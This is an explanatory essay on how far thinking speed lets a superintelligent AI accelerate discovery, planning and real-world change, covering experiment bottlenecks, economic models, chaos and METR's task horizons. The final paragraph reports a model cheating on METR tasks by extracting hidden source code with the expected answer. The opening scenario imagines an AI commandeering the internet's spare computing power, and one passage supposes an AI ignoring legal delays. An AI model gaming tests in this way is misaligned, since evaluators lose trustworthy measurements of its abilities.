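Language models show a similar curve on much more varied work, though there are fewer measurements. In the Artificial Analysis tests described earlier, roughly doubling GPT-6 Astra's writing time by going from low to medium effort raised its score by nine points, while doubling it by going from extra high to maximum raised the score by only two.

A model's score on a broad test can level off even when extra thinking time would still help on some tasks. Any such test includes questions that the model can answer at once and others that it would get wrong however long it worked. More time helps only on the questions in between, and fewer of these remain as the model solves them. On a test made up only of problems that take a day, the model would probably score close to zero after three minutes, and its score would rise steeply later.

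More thinking can also make answers worse. Suppose each step of an argument has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the conclusion. An argument of a thousand steps then succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and one of ten thousand steps almost never does. Mistakes compounded in roughly this way in the error-prone models of early 2024. A model can also find the right answer early and then reason its way to a wrong one.

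Extra thinking time is worth more when a model can check its work. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem and can recognise a correct solution, twenty independent attempts give it an 88 percent chance of success. If it cannot recognise one, it has no good way to choose between its twenty answers. This is partly why thinking time has been worth so much in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Genewein and colleagues list some results of expensive AI runs in 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, and a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time.

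Long reasoning clearly helped in these cases, which come from the field where Yudkowsky would have expected it to help. They don't show how much a given amount of extra thinking helps, because the list omits how long the models worked and how often they failed. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a business plan, so a model that thinks about one for a subjective century may have little evidence that its later drafts are better than its first.

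### A thousand years, a thousand minds or a better mind

One mind that thinks for a thousand years does as much thinking as a thousand minds that think for a year each. If the single mind runs 1,000 times as fast as the others (k = 1,000), it also finishes when they do. The single mind and the group can still achieve different things, and neither can always replace one better mind.

A single mind with a thousand subjective years is better suited to developing a long mathematical theory than a thousand separate minds with one year each. Suppose the theory has a hundred stages, each of which takes ten years of thought and makes sense only to someone who has finished the one before. The single mind has time to complete all of them. If a stage can't be divided among several minds, each of the thousand will run out of time one year into the first stage.

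Most problems can be split up and worked on in parallel to some extent, and chess engines, which can search on several processor threads at once, give an idea of how much efficiency is lost. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), Stockfish was 327 rating points stronger with eight threads than with one in very fast games, but it lost by 66 points to a single thread given eight times as long. In *SMP SF Formula*, which tested an older version in games six times as long, Stockfish gained 179 points from eight threads and 218 from eight times the thinking time. If every doubling of time is worth the same within each test, eight threads were worth between five and six times the thinking time of one.

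That penalty is mild, but the threads are parts of one program and share what they find almost instantly, while people have to explain their ideas to each other. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never worked so hard on a game, but he won after four months. Yudkowsky first took this as evidence that minds combine badly when they can only talk to one another. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

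A thousand different minds do better than one mind with more time when most minds would make the same mistake. If a proof has a subtle error that only one reader in a hundred would notice, any of the other ninety-nine may reread it for centuries without seeing the error, much as Egan's citizens spent most of a million subjective years with a wrong theory of neutron stars. The chance that a thousand independent readers would all miss it is less than one in 20,000. This doesn't hold for a thousand copies of one mind, which may all overlook the same line. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical AI models gain from working together.

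Other problems need a better mind because the available minds are unlikely to think of the solution. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet that could explain the difference. More astronomers could have searched more thoroughly, but they would not have found the planet because it did not exist. Albert Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. He needed mathematics that others had developed since Newton, so part of the wait was for that work to be finished.

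AI developers can combine these approaches in ways that employers of human researchers cannot. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) lists advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. With more hardware, a model can produce a longer chain of thought in the same time, run more lines of thought in parallel, and have a much larger working memory. Developers can also copy a system with everything it has learned, so a thousand copies could start where one system's long study ended. Copies of the same model can share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights.

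The report describes superintelligence as, at a minimum, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Even allowing for diminishing returns, the report says, it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would together reach that level. That seems plausible for problems that people could solve with enough time and staff. The systems' speed and numbers would not help with a problem as far beyond human understanding as chess is beyond a dog's, unless some of them used the time to build a better mind.

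## How far the outside world slows a fast mind

The Singularity Institute, a research group on superintelligence, once described a smarter-than-human AI following much the same plan as the humans in "That Alien Message". Within hours, the AI takes over the internet's unused computing power and solves protein folding. Two days later, a courier delivers the proteins it ordered, which assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), Kevin Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

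Kelly argues that thinking cannot supply missing data. An AI that had read all of biology would still not know how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. Many of those take months or years because researchers have to wait for the cells. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly expects AI to speed up research, perhaps a lot, but he denies that the discoveries would arrive within days, or even within the first year.

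One step of the scenario has since partly come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, so its success also supports Kelly's point about data.

### Amdahl's law

Kelly gives no figures, but a rule from computer science turns his argument into arithmetic. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If p is the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and k is the speed ratio of the mind that replaces them, then

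overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a team needs 1,000 days to develop a stronger glue, with 900 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for test results. A mind with k = 1,000,000 does the thinking in 78 seconds. The tests still take 100 days, so the glue is ready only ten times sooner.

| k | Speed-up if half the project is thinking | If 90 percent is thinking | If 99 percent is thinking |
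|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |

In the glue example, a mind with k = 100 gets nearly all of the possible speed-up. Making it another ten thousand times faster raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10.

It is easy to overestimate p, because it should include only the thinking that everything else has to wait for. If a chemist plans the next test while the current one runs, planning faster saves no time. A team could spend 90 percent of its working hours thinking and still have a p well below that.

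### Shrinking the last tenth

A fast mind would have good reason to shorten the 100 days of testing, which the formula treats as fixed. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that such a mind could choose more useful experiments, run them in parallel, and make each one quicker or more efficient. It could also replace some of them with simulations.

To see how much this might help, suppose the 100 days consist of twenty tests of five days each, run one after another. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, using invented but fairly generous numbers.

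| Change | Tests that remain | Days of waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, one after another | 100 | 10 |
| Better choice of tests | 5, one after another | 25 | 40 |
| Tests in parallel | 20, in four rounds of five | 20 | 50 |
| Simulation | 2 real tests to check the simulated ones | 10 | 100 |
| Smaller samples that set faster | 20, at half a day each | 10 | 100 |

Several of these changes can be combined. Five well-chosen tests on small samples, run in two half-day rounds, take one day and give a speed-up of a thousand. But if the finished glue also has to hold a weight for five days, the project takes six days and the speed-up falls to 167. All the waiting would have to fit into about a minute and a half for the glue to be ready even half a million times sooner.

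If thought is plentiful and experiments are scarce, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of research to designing the most useful experiments, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. Parallel testing is already routine in drug research, where robots try many chemicals at once, but it does not help when one test depends on the result of another. Simulation works best where people already know the underlying rules, and they know the rules for electronic circuits better than those for cells.

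Working at a smaller scale can save a lot of time. Drying often depends on how long moisture takes to seep out, and that time grows with the square of the thickness, so a layer a tenth as thick can dry in a hundredth of the time. But a smaller experiment can't shorten a mouse's lifespan, and a small sample may not behave like a full-sized bridge. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. These would answer Kelly's objection directly, but someone would first have to build them and show that they behave like cells.

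History offers some evidence on how often discoveries were held up by a lack of ideas and how often by a lack of data. *Think Twice* notes that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, yet the first well-documented flight carrying people was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and microscopes came more than two thousand years later. Better thinkers might have made both inventions much sooner. The pharmaceutical researcher Hendrik Luuk gives the counterexample of Archimedes, who could not have arrived at relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that Einstein had.

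*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, which brought rapid progress in radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers. It estimates that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, but calls the figure subjective. Engineers had also begun work on radar and jet engines before the war. Still, the example shows that money, staff and urgency can speed up research that depends on physical tests, though by much less than a thousandfold.

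### A simulated search for discoveries

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses a computer simulation to study how far intelligence can speed up discovery. Simulated agents work through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they can test only after confirming others. Whether a hypothesis proves useful can also depend on what the agent has already confirmed. The harder scenarios add nine useless hypotheses for every real one.

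In this simulation, an agent's intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis to test next instead of picking one at random. The "regular" agent picks the best one 10 percent of the time, the "superintelligent" agent 90 percent, and an ideal agent every time. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, whichever agent runs it. Some scenarios add approvals, which make ten important tests take 20 times as long in the digital scenarios and five times as long in the physical ones.

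Luuk ran each scenario 100 times for each agent. The table shows the average time an agent took to make all the useful discoveries it could.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Ideal agent | Advantage of superintelligent over regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge in hand, three useless for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
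| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

The first two rows differ only in the useless hypotheses. Adding them slows the superintelligent agent from 12 units to 13, but the regular agent takes more than four times as long because it wastes more tests, so the advantage of intelligence grows. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a very fast takeoff. Superintelligence has little to speed up on an easy problem, and although it has a large advantage on a hard one, it may still need a long time if each test is slow.

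The difference between 902 units and 9.4 comes almost entirely from the set-up. Both figures amount to about nine tests, at 100 units per test in the first case and one unit per test in the second. Luuk made physical tests a hundred times slower, so the ideal agent took about a hundred times as long. The result illustrates Kelly's argument but isn't independent evidence for it.

Luuk also chose the numbers that limit the advantage of intelligence. Suppose one available hypothesis in twenty is useful. The regular agent picks a useful one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent, and the superintelligent agent with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5 percent, which is about six times as likely. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches nine, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1, but can't exceed it. Replacing the regular agent with a weaker one that picks the best hypothesis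 less than 1 percent of the time raises the limit to 100, and in that comparison the superintelligent agent finished up to 55 times sooner. The simulation does not show whether a human scientist is more like the regular agent or the weaker one.

Thinking speed has no effect in Luuk's simulation. The clock runs only during tests, so every agent in effect thinks infinitely fast, and giving the regular agent a k of a million would change nothing. The simulation therefore covers only the case where thinking takes no time, and only one way of reducing the remaining time, which is to choose tests better.

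Parallel testing could change the results greatly. An agent with a thousand laboratories could test every available hypothesis at once. The time it needed would then depend mostly on the longest chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before, and its skill at guessing would matter much less. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel often does not shorten the important tests, and that so many laboratories would require money and permission. Both points are reasonable, but the simulation includes neither.

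Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption, and acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster. Suppose the ideal agent spends 500 units developing and checking an instrument that cuts a physical test from 100 units to 10. Its nine tests then take 90 units, so the total falls from about 900 to 590. A fast mind gains more from improving its tools first when the project is longer. With 100 tests, the total falls from 10,000 units to 1,500.

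Luuk also concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true as a ratio. In the digital scenario, approvals make the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the regular agent 1.6 times slower. But they add less time for the superintelligent agent (41 units) than for the regular agent (56 units). The superintelligent agent slows by a larger factor because it had so little other delay, consistent with Amdahl's law.

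### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists several things that can limit what intelligence achieves, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, the laws of physics, unpredictable systems, and human laws and habits.

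Amodei thinks the outside world will tightly constrain AI at first, but that AI will gradually find ways round some of these limits. For example, an AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow experiment on animals. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, about ten times the usual rate.

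Amodei bases this on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. One is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei adds that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the time experiments take. But those researchers may also have had better equipment and more funding, and examples of successful discoveries leave out the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory.

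Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one. Both mean a speed-up of a hundred times or more, but a single year leaves less time for experiments, which take a minimum time and often have to follow one another. If a cure takes five rounds of experiments and each round lasts a year, a thousand research groups could develop a thousand cures in five years, but none could finish in one.

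On the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Dario Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings and existing laws and institutions will hold AI back more than Amodei expects (*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a decade of growth in AI research could bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual rate. That figure depends on how fast AI research effort grows and how much is gained by having many researchers work at once.

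### What economists add

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built an economic model around Amodei's phrase. The model treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and calculates how quickly a fixed budget produces progress. That rate depends on how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

Jones mostly uses a harmonic mean, an average in which low values count heavily and which also underlies Amdahl's law. If a project has two equally important tasks and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean only doubles, whereas an ordinary average would rise without limit.

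In the examples below, a third of the research budget is initially spent on machines and other non-labour costs. Jones then supposes that AI becomes infinitely good at some of the tasks.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Largest increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
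| The same, plus half of human tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90 percent of human tasks | 225 times |

The share of tasks that AI can take over matters far more to the speed of research than how good it is at them. Even infinitely skilled AI can't make progress ten times faster unless it takes over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly every task is mental, but possibly only modest ones in drug development and particle physics. The economy as a whole may gain less than the fastest fields, because people need many different things and the slowest sectors limit total growth.

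Some of these figures overstate how much faster the work would get done. If a third of the work takes no time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, the square of 1.5, because his researchers also put the money they save into the remaining tasks. Extra money can pay for more patients in a trial, but it can't shorten a five-year trial to one year. For work that is mostly waiting, Amdahl's law probably gives the better estimate.

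The evidence that slow tasks matter this much is suggestive. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of fields and found that the harmonic mean suited the typical field. But the study compared teams of people, so it may not apply to machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Similarly, AlphaFold did one part of drug design extremely well without transforming the rest.

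More recent work reaches a similar conclusion for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on earlier growth models in which rapid progress at some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks lag behind. It notes that growth slows as humans become the limiting factor. AI research also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that this need could limit progress severely or only slightly, depending on how large the experiments have to be.

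### Contests that go to the faster side

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Gwern points out that a trader who is a nanosecond faster than a rival may win most of the trades and turn the rival's profit into a loss. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so where a firm puts its computer can matter as much as how fast it runs.

The assumption that fast thought means fast change poorly describes even high-speed trading. The quickest trader needs only a slight lead to take most of the profit, and once a firm always arrives first, becoming a thousand times faster may earn it nothing more. Rewards depend on who comes first, so they can be far larger or smaller than you would expect from the difference in speed.

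Another of Gwern's examples is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It detects which shape the person's hand is starting to make and forms the winning one just in time. The robot needs a fast camera and fast fingers but almost no intelligence. A mind with k = 1,000,000 would know which shape to make, but it would still lose with an ordinary mechanical hand because the hand would form the shape too late.

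AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, played the video game StarCraft II, in which players command whole armies in real time. A machine can direct each soldier faster and more precisely than any person can, which raised the question of how much of AlphaStar's success came from speed. To make the contest fairer, DeepMind limited the 2019 version to 22 actions in any five seconds. That version still ranked above 99.8 percent of players, so its success did not depend on giving orders at a superhuman rate. Its precision may still have helped, because the limit did not make each action less precise.

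These contests suit fast machines because they can observe, act and see the result almost immediately. Breaking into a computer network can be similar, and Luuk accepts that slow experiments offer little protection there. An attacker can try one method after another at the speed of the computers involved, unless the defenders make important actions wait for a person's approval.

### Drug trials, buildings and courts

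Drug development has few of these advantages. Luuk writes that making a new molecule takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Robots working in parallel can't test every molecule either. Chemists estimate that there are about 10^33 potentially interesting drug-like molecules, which would take more than 10^21 years to test at a billion a day. A mind that picks good candidates can avoid almost all of that work, but it still has to wait to see how patients respond.

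Better thinking might shorten clinical trials by producing more effective drugs. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a large study to separate its benefit from chance. A drug that plainly works needs less evidence. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. A treatment for ageing would be harder to test quickly because its benefits may take decades to appear, so researchers would need early signs in the body that reliably predict those benefits.

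Design can avoid only some of the delays in construction. An AI could plan a building in seconds, and factories could make many of its parts at the same time. But builders have to put up the lower floors before the upper ones, and concrete takes time to harden. Engineers usually judge its strength after 28 days. To save those weeks, a builder can use steel or a faster-setting mix, which may cost more.

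Legal delays are often deliberate. In a US federal court, a defendant normally has 21 days to respond to a lawsuit, even if an AI wrote the complaint in one second, because the rule exists to give people time to think. Planning inquiries and elections also give people time to object, so a faster mind can't shorten them just by doing its own part sooner. It would have to break the rules or persuade people to change them. Amodei assumes that an AI with good values wouldn't cause harm or break the law to save time. An AI without such values might ignore legal delays, though it would still face physical ones, such as the time concrete takes to set.

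## How far ahead a superhuman mind can plan

A fast mind waiting 28 days for concrete to harden could spend the time planning, and at k = 1,000 it would have about 77 subjective years to do so. How much this would help depends on how far ahead anyone can predict, and on whether a good long-term plan needs detailed predictions.

### The chief executive and the adviser

In 2022, Barak and Edelman made the best-known case against superhuman long-term planning. They accept that AI may far outperform people in many fields and that someone may build an AI that plans over years, but they doubt that such an AI would beat people who use AI for shorter tasks.

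They sort goals mainly by how soon anyone can judge the result. A bridge design counts as short-term even though the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test whether it will hold before building it. A strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years counts as long-term, because its value remains uncertain until someone carries it out. One reader objected that scientists also pursue plans whose value is uncertain in advance. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was far from obvious that the outline would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

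Barak and Edelman argue that predictions about a complicated system get worse the further ahead they reach, until no method beats a simple rule of thumb. They therefore think skill at handling information helps most over a middle range of days, months or perhaps a few years. They expect AI to be far better than people at engineering, but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. In the first, a human chief executive consults an AI adviser, which simulates the effects of each decision and explains its suggestions in terms people can check. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for example. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can summarise. Like a chess engine that gives up its queen, it can justify a move only by listing a vast tree of replies and counter-replies. The board has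 to trust it blindly for years, because the benefits come only if the company sticks to the plan. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, since one unforeseen event can make most of the tree irrelevant.

They also think long-term planning is hard to teach by trial and error. Suppose a system gets its only reward at the end, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It gets through ten steps about 60 percent of the time, but through a hundred steps only 0.6 percent of the time, so it rarely has a success to learn from. A company also cannot rerun its last decade millions of times, the way a chess program can replay a position. They add that training on short tasks is unlikely to produce long-term goals, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes.

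A footnote by Barak and Edelman gives some evidence against the idea that people with AI tools will keep up. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. This doesn't refute their argument, since they class chess as a short-term task, but it does mean that a human chief executive's contribution has to come from something that chess lacks.

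### What the Swedish scores show

Barak and Edelman's evidence about leaders comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. The average score is 5, and the standard deviation is 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
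| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick handling of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average, but they clearly do not.

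But that doesn't follow if leadership depends on many traits. Suppose it depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which the test measures, and that companies choose people who are three standard deviations above average on the total. Those people will average only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. This is close to the figure for the heads of large companies, even though the test score in this example matters as much as every other trait. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly objects that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would also explain the data.

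In the same table, however, chief executives' scores rise with company size, which points the other way because larger companies probably need more complicated plans. The scores show who gets each job, not who does it well, and medical schools select for academic ability much more directly than voters do. At most, the data suggest that high test scores are not enough to make someone a leader, and they can't show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

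### How errors grow

The claim that prediction fails with distance has a firmer basis in mathematics. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow roughly exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error δ, and errors grow at rate λ, then after time t the error is about δ × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ, which gives the forecast horizon:

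T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

When errors grow exponentially, the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even much better measurements add little time. Suppose a weather forecaster's starting temperatures are wrong by a quarter of a degree, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by eight degrees. The error has to double five times to get there, so if it doubles every two days, the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add ln(1,000)/ln(2), or about ten, doublings, which would extend the forecast by about twenty days.

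| Starting error | Doublings until the forecast is useless | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 degrees | 5 | 10 days |
| A thousand times smaller | 15 | 30 days |
| A million times smaller | 25 | 50 days |

Real weather is even harder to predict. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in whole storm systems, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. AI Impacts puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 10 days, and other estimates put it at about two weeks. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, over a period when computers became vastly faster.

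Some systems become unpredictable much sooner. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

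Thinking speed does not appear in the formula. A faster mind can learn more from the same measurements, find better equations, and finish a calculation before the weather arrives. But it can't deduce the position of air that nobody has measured. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Any limit on what it could predict also applies to every lesser mind, however fast.

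This rules out some of the more elaborate plots people attribute to superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends in tiny factories able to kill everyone. Some activity in the brain seems to be chaotic, with errors growing by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second. At that rate, a thousand times more accurate brain scan would extend a neuron-by-neuron prediction by less than seven seconds. People are still predictable in other ways. Someone who has turned up to work every Monday for ten years will probably turn up next Monday.

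### Planning without detailed prediction

Many good plans don't depend on knowing exactly what will happen. Someone who expects trouble of an unknown kind can save money, make allies and avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. A firm that grows 20 percent a year by taking whatever opportunities turn up will be about six times as large after ten years, even if nobody could have predicted them. Unlike the weather, wealth and technology have not settled around a long-run average, so early gains can keep compounding.

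Barak answers that simple rules already capture this sort of steady trend, so a cleverer planner has little to add. That seems right about predicting the trend, but it is less convincing about achieving the growth, because a firm has to find and exploit each opportunity, and better engineering or negotiation helps every time.

A program for kalah, a board game in which players move and capture stones, shows how short plans can add up to a long-term advantage. Its programmer describes it in *Against long term thinking*. A game lasts 20 to 30 moves and ends when one player has no stones left on their own side of the board. That player wins all the stones on the opponent's side, which can be a large bonus. When the program looked four or five moves ahead, it won points early but lost to people who planned for the bonus. When it looked seven or eight moves ahead, it won every game by a wide margin,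 even though it still didn't consider the end of the game until the last few moves. Scoring late in an eight-move window usually comes from good control of the board, which also helps a player win the bonus.

The program also played only the first move of each eight-move plan, then made a new eight-move plan. Frequent replanning can substitute for much of the foresight that chaos makes impossible. If the errors in a plan double every hour, they grow about 17-million-fold between daily corrections, but only 12 percent between corrections made every ten minutes.

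A high speed ratio could help an AI replan more often. A company may take weeks to agree on a new budget, while a fast AI could redo it every few minutes. The advantage stops when the AI replans faster than new information arrives, as it would for a doctor who gets one set of blood results a day. It also depends on being able to act on each new plan. A ship's computer can calculate a better course every second, but the ship may take several minutes to turn.

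Control can also make a system easier to predict. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) normally swings chaotically, but *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that fast enough vibration can hold it upright. Good pinball players avoid shots that send the ball bouncing between bumpers. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues more generally that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

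*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* also argues that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning, yet humans plan railways and pensions in the same chaotic world. The question is how much predictable structure humans have yet to find, and there is no obvious reason to think they have found nearly all of it. AI Impacts takes chaos more seriously than most, but it also thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence. It argues that chaos makes the gap in skill smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

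Barak and Edelman make a strong case against the idea that an AI chief executive would get ahead through a ten-year plan that nobody can follow. Their conclusion that people could keep up is weaker, because an AI that did each month's work better than its rivals could end up far ahead without such a plan. Its rivals might do the same with their own AI tools, so the outcome would depend on who had better tools and used them sooner, rather than on who could plan furthest ahead.

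### How METR measures the task horizon

Most of the evidence about whether present systems can handle long pieces of work comes from task horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the tasks' lengths. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks, and a model's horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original tests combined three sets of tasks so that one scale could cover both very weak and very strong models. One set has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

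METR fits a smooth curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h gives p = 1/2. Because h is in human working time, it doesn't show how long the model takes.

These horizons have grown fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months in the original trend from 2019 to 2025,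 and that more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

The horizon is much shorter when the work has to be more reliable. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50 percent success and 63 minutes for 80 percent. It later lowered the 50 percent figure to about 12 hours. If the same curve holds, the horizon at 90 percent would be about 14 minutes. An employer who can check the result and try again may care most about the 50 percent figure, but someone who has to get a job right the first time would need to use a much shorter horizon.

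### Why the long measurements are unreliable

METR warned in May that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its original estimates relied on tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Without some tasks that a model fails, a test cannot show where the model's success rate drops off. Lee reports that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

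The human times are uncertain too. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every recalculation, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value on it. However, METR may have used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

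Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR said the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

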